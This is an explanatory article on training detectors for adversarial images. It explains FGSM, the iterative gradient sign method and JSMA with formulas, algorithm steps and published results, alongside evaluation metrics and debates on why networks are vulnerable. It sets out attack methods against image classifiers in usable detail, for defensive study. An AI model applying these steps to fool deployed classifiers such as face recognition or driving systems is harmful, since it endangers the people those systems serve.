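# Training adversarial-example detectors on FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool attacks

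## What adversarial examples and their detectors are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The usual example is a photograph, such as the panda in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). A network labels the original "panda" but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. A detector is a separate model that labels an input as clean or adversarial. Its builder usually generates altered images to train it on, often with one or more of three attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel a little; the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels a lot; and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Work on detectors continues; *GraphRectify* (2026), for instance, is about transferring a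 detector from one neural network to another.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A grey image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each number is commonly stored in eight bits, so it runs from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that eight-bit storage discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Many researchers divide the values by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. On either scale, an image with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, and altering the image moves the point.

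Most experiments on detectors use one of three image collections. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each is a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32×32 pixels and 3,072 values. ImageNet is much bigger, and is the source of the yearly recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) reports that ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images of 256×256 pixels in 1,000 classes, which comes to nearly 200,000 values per colour image.

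A classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes one score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The target classifier is the one that an attack aims at and a detector protects.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on one image whose correct class is known. The commonly used cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If the classifier gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat", the loss is about 0.36. If that probability falls to 0.2, the loss rises to about 1.61.

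Training lowers the loss by adjusting the classifier's internal parameters, its weights. The training program computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. It computes these rates of change by back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers of the network. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) notes that back-propagation can continue through the first layer to the pixels. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one number per pixel value. An entry of 0.5 means that raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use this gradient to change the image in the direction that increases the loss.

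A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its two highest class scores tie. For example, the classifier might output "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other. The boundaries are flat for a linear classifier but can curve for a deep network. Making an adversarial example means pushing an image across a boundary without changing what a person sees in it.

### Adversarial examples and those who make them

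The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the shortest perturbation r that would make the classifier give x + r the label l while keeping every pixel of x + r within the permitted range. This problem generally can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it with a numerical search that traded the length of r against the loss for the label l. They used the search to make AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". The search was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues later offered FGSM as a quick replacement.

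An experiment on MNIST by Szegedy and colleagues suggests that adversarial images fool a network because of the direction of the change, not merely because they are noisy. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one of their networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, misclassify every image. Larger random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the images.

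Attacks differ in their aim and in what the attacker knows. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted attack seeks any wrong label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the usual terms for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

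Black-box attackers can train a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the altered images also fool the real target, which they sometimes do. Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST images to fool a network with 200-unit layers, and 20.3% of those images also fooled a network with 100-unit layers.

FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool are white-box attacks in their basic form because they need derivatives of the classifier's outputs or loss. People building a detector normally have access to the target classifier, so they can run these attacks. However, a white-box attacker may also know about the detector, and the basic versions of these attacks are not designed to evade one.

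### The size of a perturbation

Researchers use three measures of how slight a change is. Suppose an attack changes four grey pixels from (120, 64, 200, 31) to (123, 64, 196, 31). The perturbation is the difference, (3, 0, −4, 0).

- Its L0 size is the number of pixels that changed, which is 2.
- Its L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(3² + 0² + (−4)² + 0²) = √25 = 5.
- Its L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of sign, which is 4.

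On the scale from 0 to 1, the L2 and L∞ sizes shrink by a factor of 255, to about 0.020 and 0.016, and the L0 size remains 2. Papers may use different scales, so their figures may need converting before they are compared. They may also count changes to colour images differently. Serban and colleagues count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while a count of the separate values can be three times as high. Szegedy and colleagues report distortion as the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so their 0.065 on MNIST's 784 pixels corresponds to an L2 size of about 1.8.

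An attack often has a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation it may use under a stated measure. The same ε allows very different perturbations under different measures. An L∞ budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image lets all 3,072 values change by 4 each, which gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 222. An L0 budget of 4 allows changes to only four pixels, but those may go from black to white.

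Researchers conventionally study small perturbations, but not every attacker needs to keep them small. Serban and colleagues observe that in many deployments no person looks at the inputs, so a large perturbation would work just as well. They add that someone who wants to fool a self-driving car could cover the stop sign.

### What a detector does, and what it leaves undone

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues trained an image classifier in the normal way, froze its weights, and attached a detector, a small second network, to one of its inner layers. The detector uses the values that layer computes to estimate the probability that the image is adversarial. Adding it doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Other detectors work directly on the pixels, before the image reaches the classifier.

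An alternative to detection is to make the classifier robust, so that it still labels the altered panda "panda". The best-known method is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the classifier's training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. According to NIST, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean images. A detector that leaves the classifier's weights unchanged avoids that loss of accuracy, but it raises false alarms and can't supply the correct label for an altered image it catches.

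In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that detection is, in one important sense, no easier than classification, even though a detector only has to flag an altered input. His proof treats the classifier and detector as a single model that may either label an input or reject it. Such a model is robust on a clean image x, within a budget ε, if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn any such model into a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust within ε/2.

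Suppose an altered image lies within ε/2 of x. If the model accepts the image, its label is correct, and the new classifier uses that label. If the model rejects it, the new classifier searches all the points within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the model accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is such a point. Any accepted point it finds lies at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the model's label for that point is correct.

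For a deep network this search is far too slow to run, so the theorem does not yield a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to test whether detectors' reported results are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 implies that a classifier, however slow, can achieve 90% at 4/255. The best classifier known at the time, without extra training data, reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any then known.

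A detector can still score well on FGSM images. Tramèr's definition covers every alteration within the budget, and a single attack produces only a tiny part of those, so recognising that attack's images is a much weaker achievement than meeting the definition.

### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to a flagged input is to refuse it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous machine could switch off autonomous operation, call for a human and warn that somebody may be manipulating the system. A face recognition system could ask a person to check the identity. These responses all need an acceptable fallback in the time available, which is easier to arrange at a passport desk than in a moving car.

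Some commercial systems already send uncertain inputs to people, though not always through an adversarial-example detector. NIST describes a phishing-webpage detection product that sent uncertain inputs to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these inputs. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients. There is no particular reason to expect a detector trained only on FGSM, JSMA or DeepFool to recognise such changes.

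### How researchers score a detector

The most common score is accuracy, the share of images that the detector labels correctly, on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. Metzen and colleagues build this set by adding an altered version of every test image, so CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images become 20,000. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and so does one that labels everything clean.

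On such a set, accuracy is the average of the share of adversarial images that the detector catches and the share of clean images that it lets through. A detector that catches 90% of the adversarial images and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones has an accuracy of 90%, and so does one that catches 80% and flags no clean images. Their false-positive rates (the share of clean images wrongly flagged) are 10% and zero, and this difference matters more when attacks are rare.

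The choice of images for the adversarial half also matters. In their main comparisons on CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues chose for each attack the smallest budget that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Up to 30% of the "adversarial" images in those tests may therefore have failed to fool the classifier, and the detector still had to flag them. Other researchers keep only the images that fool the classifier, which makes the test somewhat different.

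Accuracy also depends on a threshold. A detector normally gives each image a score and flags the image if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial images but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of adversarial images caught against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

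A detector might score three clean images 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three adversarial images 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one clean and one adversarial image, so the area under the ROC curve is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels four of the six images correctly, an accuracy of 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the accuracy to 0.83 but doesn't change the area. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high area means that the scores rank the images well, but whoever installs the detector still has to find a threshold that works, possibly without having seen the attack it will face.

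## The fast gradient sign method: a small change to every pixel

FGSM makes an adversarial image in a single step. It raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, ε, and picks for each one the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues define it as

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J)

where x is the clean image, J is the loss for its correct label, and ∇J is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.

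### Why the formula uses the sign

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss as far as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The true loss is too complicated for an exact answer, so FGSM replaces it with a linear approximation around x. If the gradient has entries g₁ to gₙ and the perturbation has entries r₁ to rₙ, then

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

An L∞ budget limits each rᵢ separately, so the attacker can choose each one independently. The term gᵢrᵢ reaches its maximum, ε|gᵢ|, when rᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Making this choice for every pixel value gives r = ε · sign(∇J). This raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, and no other perturbation within the budget raises it more.

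Measuring the size of the change differently would give a different attack. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the best first-order step for a family of size measures. Under an L2 budget, this step points along the gradient, so the pixels with the largest gradient entries change the most.

### Computing an FGSM image

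1. In the forward pass, the program runs the classifier on x and computes the loss for the correct label.
2. In the backward pass, it back-propagates that loss to the pixels to get the gradient.
3. It takes the sign of every gradient entry.
4. It multiplies the signs by ε and adds them to the image.
5. It clips the result, moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of the range.

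Suppose four pixels have values (120, 64, 200, 254), the gradient entries are (0.02, −0.5, 0.0001, 0.03), and ε = 4. Adding ε times the sign of each gradient entry gives (124, 60, 204, 258), and clipping lowers the last value to 255. The second and third pixels both change by 4, even though the second gradient entry is 5,000 times the size of the third.

The clipping step is optional in CleverHans, the software library described by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. It is probably worth switching on when generating training images for a detector. Without it, some altered images will contain pixel values that no ordinary image has, and the detector could learn to rely on those values.

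FGSM also has a targeted form, which makes a chosen wrong label more likely by subtracting the signed gradient of the loss for that label.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, and offered FGSM's success as evidence. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets scattered densely through image space, perhaps because deep networks are so non-linear.

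The argument for the method starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average absolute size of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n. For the same ε and m, the shift is larger when the image has more pixels.

If the average absolute gradient of the score over an MNIST image's 784 pixels is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the method shifts the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784, though no pixel moves by more than 0.1. Random noise is much less effective because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If every gradient entry has a size of 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical shift is only √784 × 0.001 = 0.028.

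Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. One common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. If the network as a whole is nearly linear around an image, an attack derived for a linear model should work on it too. Goodfellow and colleagues found high error rates on FGSM images:

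| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

The first two classifiers are linear, and for logistic regression FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes are easy to see, though people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because the researchers had preprocessed those images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

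They also varied ε for a single MNIST image and plotted the maxout network's class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples occurred only in tiny pockets. A radial basis function network, whose units are highly nonlinear and respond only near particular points, mislabelled 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

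### Evidence against the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect need not increase. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. They needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to get 99% of the test digits misclassified. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 for both, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

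They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. Pushing an image across the classifier's boundary meant turning the black half visibly grey and then white, which changes the class for a person too.

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to boundary tilting. In their picture, natural images lie on a thin sheet inside the much larger space of all possible images. A decision boundary can cut the sheet at right angles or lean until it lies almost flat against it. Both boundaries may separate the natural images equally well, but the leaning one passes close to all of them, so a short step off the sheet crosses it. A linear classifier can have such a boundary, but linearity alone doesn't produce one. In their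 experiments, boundaries tilted more when regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions during training) was weak.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend a modified version of the linear view. Designers usually set a network's initial weights to a typical size that shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times as many pixels should double the shift in the score instead of quadrupling it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256×256 pixels and found that the vulnerability of their convolutional networks grew with the square root of the number of pixel values. The growth disappeared under strong regularisation, which may explain why Tanay and Griffin's regularised linear classifiers didn't show it. Across several training methods, the average size of the gradient also predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly.

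*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tests the linear explanation most directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and the paper gives a way to find every region that a straight line passes through. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed within one if the linear explanation held strictly. It also usually crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250% on average. In networks that had undergone adversarial training, the line crossed fewer regions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that excess linearity causes the weakness.

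These measurements rule out the strict version, but FGSM can succeed without it. The loss only has to rise overall along the step, which it can do even if the gradient changes a good deal. The size of the step also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested gradient size against perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, and a linear approximation tends to be more accurate over such a small step.

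Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers have reached no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis suspect superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so that the features interfere. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) notes that researchers still widely use and improve FGSM despite their doubts about the linear assumption.

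### Why one step overshoots or misses

FGSM changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, regardless of where the decision boundary is. If moving every pixel by 0.02 would be enough to change the label, an attack with ε = 0.1 still moves every pixel by 0.1, five times as far as needed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example.

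A large step can also fail to fool the classifier, because the gradient describes the loss only near the clean image. Along the step, the predicted label might change from "cat" to "dog" at ε = 3 and back to "cat" at ε = 6. An attack with ε = 8 would skip the adversarial examples in between and produce an image that the classifier labels correctly.

Increasing ε therefore strengthens the attack less than one might expect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with ε measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 76.8% on clean images, 40.7% on FGSM images with ε = 2, and 36.7% with ε = 16. A larger step sometimes weakened a one-step attack aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, with accuracy rising from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. Detector training data generated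 with FGSM will thus include many altered images that don't fool the classifier.

### The iterative gradient sign attack

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced this attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* as the "basic iterative method". It starts at the clean image and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

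where α is the step size. The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value as well as within the permitted range. They used α = 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so 20 steps cost about 20 times as much as FGSM.

The iterative attack's perturbation is also less uniform. FGSM with ε = 4 changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly 4, unless clipping limits the change. In the iterative attack, a pixel whose gradient changes sign along the way may end up only 1 or 3 away from its original value.

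In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 16. An Inception v3 network mislabelled 65% of the FGSM images, 78% of the basic iterative ones and 100% (rounded) of those from an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class. The order reversed when they tried the successful images on a second copy of the network with different starting weights, which mislabelled 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of the basic iterative ones and 13% of the least-likely-class ones. They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network they were made for.

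The basic iterative method is closely related to projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made a standard test of robustness. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image.

### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the resulting perturbation can reveal that label to the model. Kurakin and colleagues found this "label leaking" when they trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. The trained network was more accurate on FGSM images with ε = 8 (88.7%) than on clean test images (76.6%).

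They argue that one step with the true label is such a simple and predictable transformation that a network can learn to recognise it. The effect vanished when they made the images without the true label, or with an iterative attack, whose output is more varied. They advise replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. They also found that training with a fixed ε made a network robust only to that ε, so they recommend drawing a new value for each image.

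*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) complicates this account by reporting that networks did better on FGSM images than on clean ones even when the attack had no access to the true labels. Training had changed the loss function so that, over a certain range of ε, a step along the gradient's sign lowered the loss. In that case the attack is failing, and the network need not be using any information in the perturbation.

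A later experiment shows that networks can recognize which label was used to compute an FGSM perturbation. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on FGSM versions of CIFAR-10 images, then gave each image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label. A network that ignored the perturbation would output the random label about 10% of the time. The trained networks output it for up to about 40% of images when ε was 8/255, and for more than 90% when ε was 16/255.

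One of these networks scored 75.9% on clean images, 99.3% on FGSM images and 0.1% on PGD images. Researchers call this collapse against multi-step attacks "catastrophic overfitting", and *SORA* (2026) is a recent attempt to prevent it. Removing one filter from the network's first layer cut its FGSM score to 13.0% and barely affected its clean score.

A detector trained on FGSM images could take a similar shortcut, and its task is easier because it only has to notice the pattern, not work out which label produced it. A detector attached to a frozen classifier can't influence the perturbations, whereas He and colleagues' networks did, because every change to their weights also changed the gradient. But FGSM still moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, and any detector could learn that regularity.

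## The Jacobian saliency map attack: a large change to a few pixels

JSMA alters as few pixels as it can but changes each one a lot, often from black to white. It is a targeted attack that keeps altering pixels until the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label or the number of changes reaches a limit. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They expected it to be useful for inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images.

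### The forward derivative

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which has one number per pixel value. JSMA needs to know how each pixel affects each class separately, so it uses a matrix with one number for every combination of pixel and class. Mathematicians call this matrix the Jacobian, and Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative. Its entry for pixel i and class j is

∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness and Zⱼ is the classifier's score for the class. For an MNIST image and ten classes, the matrix has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries. The original program computed them by applying the chain rule forwards from the pixels, layer by layer. Back-propagation gives the same matrix with one backward pass per class.

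Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that they trained to round each of two inputs to 0 or 1 and compute the logical AND of the results. For inputs of 1 and 0.37, it output 0.11. Raising the second input to 0.43, which still rounds to 0, increased the output to 0.95. The forward derivative is large in this narrow region and small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a slight change will have a big effect.

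### The saliency map

A saliency map rates every pixel by its influence on a network's output. Researchers first used such maps to visualise how networks reach their predictions. In JSMA, the rating measures how much a pixel would help the attacker. For a target class t, the program takes two numbers from the Jacobian for each pixel:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over every class j except t

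The pixel's saliency is αᵢ × |βᵢ| if αᵢ is positive and βᵢ is negative. Otherwise it is zero.

The attack considers only pixels with a positive αᵢ and a negative βᵢ, which means that brightening them would raise the target's score and lower the total score of the other classes. Both conditions matter because the label depends only on which score is highest, and all the scores can rise together. Multiplying the magnitudes of αᵢ and βᵢ favours pixels that have a strong effect on both. A pixel with α = 4 and β = −4 has a saliency of 16, while one with α = 7 and β = −1 has a saliency of 7.

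An attacker can also darken pixels instead of brightening them. In that case both conditions are reversed: αᵢ must be negative and βᵢ positive.

### Why JSMA changes pixels in pairs

Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so JSMA looks for pairs that meet them jointly. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | α (target class) | β (other classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 |
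| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 |

Pixel p would raise the target class's score a great deal, but it fails because it would also slightly raise the other classes' scores. Pixel q would greatly lower the other classes' scores, but it fails because it would also slightly lower the target's. Together they qualify because each pixel's large effect outweighs the other's small one, giving a saliency of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Pixels in larger groups could offset one another in the same way, but there are many more such groups to check.

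This reasoning applies to the raw class scores, which Papernot and colleagues used because the softmax function produces extreme derivatives. Some versions of JSMA use the probabilities instead. Probabilities add up to 1, so any rise in the target's probability equals the total fall in the others, and β is always −α. The two conditions are then equivalent, the saliency of a pair is the square of its α, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest α. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Carlini and Wagner, calls the score version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F.

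### The algorithm

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Add up α and β for every pair of available pixels, and pick the qualifying pair with the highest saliency.
3. Change both pixels by a fixed amount, θ, and clip them to the permitted range.
4. Drop any changed pixel that is now saturated, meaning completely black or white, from the list of available pixels.
5. Classify the new image. Stop if it has the target label, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit Υ, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

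Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each chosen pixel becomes white in one step and never changes again. They set Υ to 14.5% of the pixels, which on MNIST allows 56 rounds and 112 changed pixels. The search is greedy, so it takes the best pair in each round and never reverses an earlier choice.

A smaller θ spreads the perturbation over more pixels. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) tested a variant of JSMA on MNIST. When they cut θ from 1 to 0.1 and let no pixel change by more than 0.5, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, and the average L2 size of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71. Anyone who generates JSMA images to train a detector should therefore record θ as well as Υ.

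Failed attempts are easy to remove because the program checks whether it reached the target. According to the technical report on CleverHans by Papernot and colleagues, the library's version returns the altered image, whether it reached the target label, and how many values changed. An attempt that misses its target may still have made the classifier give a different wrong label, so the label is worth checking before discarding the image.

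### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network with a test accuracy of 99.41%, based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits. For each of 30,000 MNIST images, they tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The hardest labels to reach were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9.

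The success rate also depends on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, used the same θ and Υ on a LeNet-5 network with 99.98% training accuracy, compared with 98.93% for the original network. JSMA succeeded in 87.68% of attempts on the training images and changed about 44 pixels on average. On a second network, with 99.34% training accuracy, it succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on test images.

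Darkening pixels worked less well. With θ = −1, Papernot and colleagues succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. They suggest that removing bright pixels leaves the network with less information for recognising any digit. Most of an MNIST image is also black already, which leaves few pixels to darken and probably contributes to the lower success rate. Wiyatno and Xu succeeded on every digit by darkening, but they set no limit on the number of changes and counted only the easiest target for each image.

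JSMA usually changes more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own L0 attack, which starts by allowing every pixel to change and then rules out the least useful ones. For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, JSMA-F 45 and JSMA-Z 56. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 13, 110 and 58, respectively.

One cause of the waste is that JSMA-Z gives equal weight to every class other than the target. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15. JSMA-Z rejects this pixel, although the least likely class has no realistic chance of becoming the label. Combey and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each non-target class's derivative by that class's current probability, so that unlikely classes have little influence. On MNIST test images, the change raised the success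 rate from 87.34% to 96.98% and cut the average number of altered pixels from 44.6 to 38.1. Also favouring pixels with more room to brighten raised the success rate to 98.68% and cut the average to 35.5 pixels.

### Whether people can still read the digits

Papernot and colleagues showed digits to people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People recognised 97.4% of the unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. For altered images with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, the figures were 95% and 90%. Above that threshold, people named only 71% correctly.

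A share of 14.29% is 112 of 784 pixels, the most the attack could change in its 56 rounds, so nearly all of its images should have remained readable. The size of each change mattered less than the number of changes. People identified the digits about as accurately as they did in the original images when θ was between −0.7 and 0.7, and identified 90% correctly when θ was +1.

The study doesn't support Papernot and colleagues' conclusion that humans cannot perceive the perturbation. Participants were asked to read the digits, not to judge whether they had been altered, and white specks on a black background can be obvious without making a digit hard to read. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changes fewer pixels, yet they describe its digit images as visually noticeable.

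### The cost of the pair search

An image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an MNIST image, with 784 values, has 306,936. JSMA treats the three colour values of a pixel separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and 4,717,056 pairs, about 15 times as many. In every round, the program has to score all the pairs again except those that include a pixel it has dropped. Papernot and colleagues found that building the saliency map took more computation than any other part of the attack.

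The full search is impractical on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner used images of 299×299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, and estimated that each round would take 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) operations. They tried dropping the pair search, but the success rate fell sharply, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

The search is faster if it checks only the more promising pairs. *Adversarial-Playground* (Norton and Qi, 2017) required at least one pixel of each pair to be among those with the strongest effect on the target class. If 15% of the pixels qualify, an MNIST image has about 85,000 pairs left to check. With a limit of Υ = 15%, the restricted search succeeded on 81.6% of the test images and took 0.47 seconds per image, compared with 82.4% and 0.75 seconds for the full search. Letting 30% of the pixels qualify raised the success rate to 84.4%, slightly above the full search.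 This can happen because choosing the best pair in each round does not always lead to the best sequence of changes.

Better programming saves more time without changing the search. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans version 50 times faster without affecting its results. Combey and colleagues took 3,964 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time and about 250 seconds to attack them as a batch, which includes waiting for the slowest image to finish.

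### Untargeted versions

Someone generating training images for a detector may not care which wrong label the classifier gives. The simplest approach is to run JSMA for every wrong class and keep the image with the fewest changed pixels, but with ten classes this takes nine attacks per image.

Wiyatno and Xu offer two alternatives. Non-targeted JSMA lowers the score or probability of the correct class and stops as soon as any other class overtakes it. In each round, maximal JSMA considers every class and both brightening and darkening, then makes the change with the highest saliency, so it may brighten one pair of pixels and darken the next.

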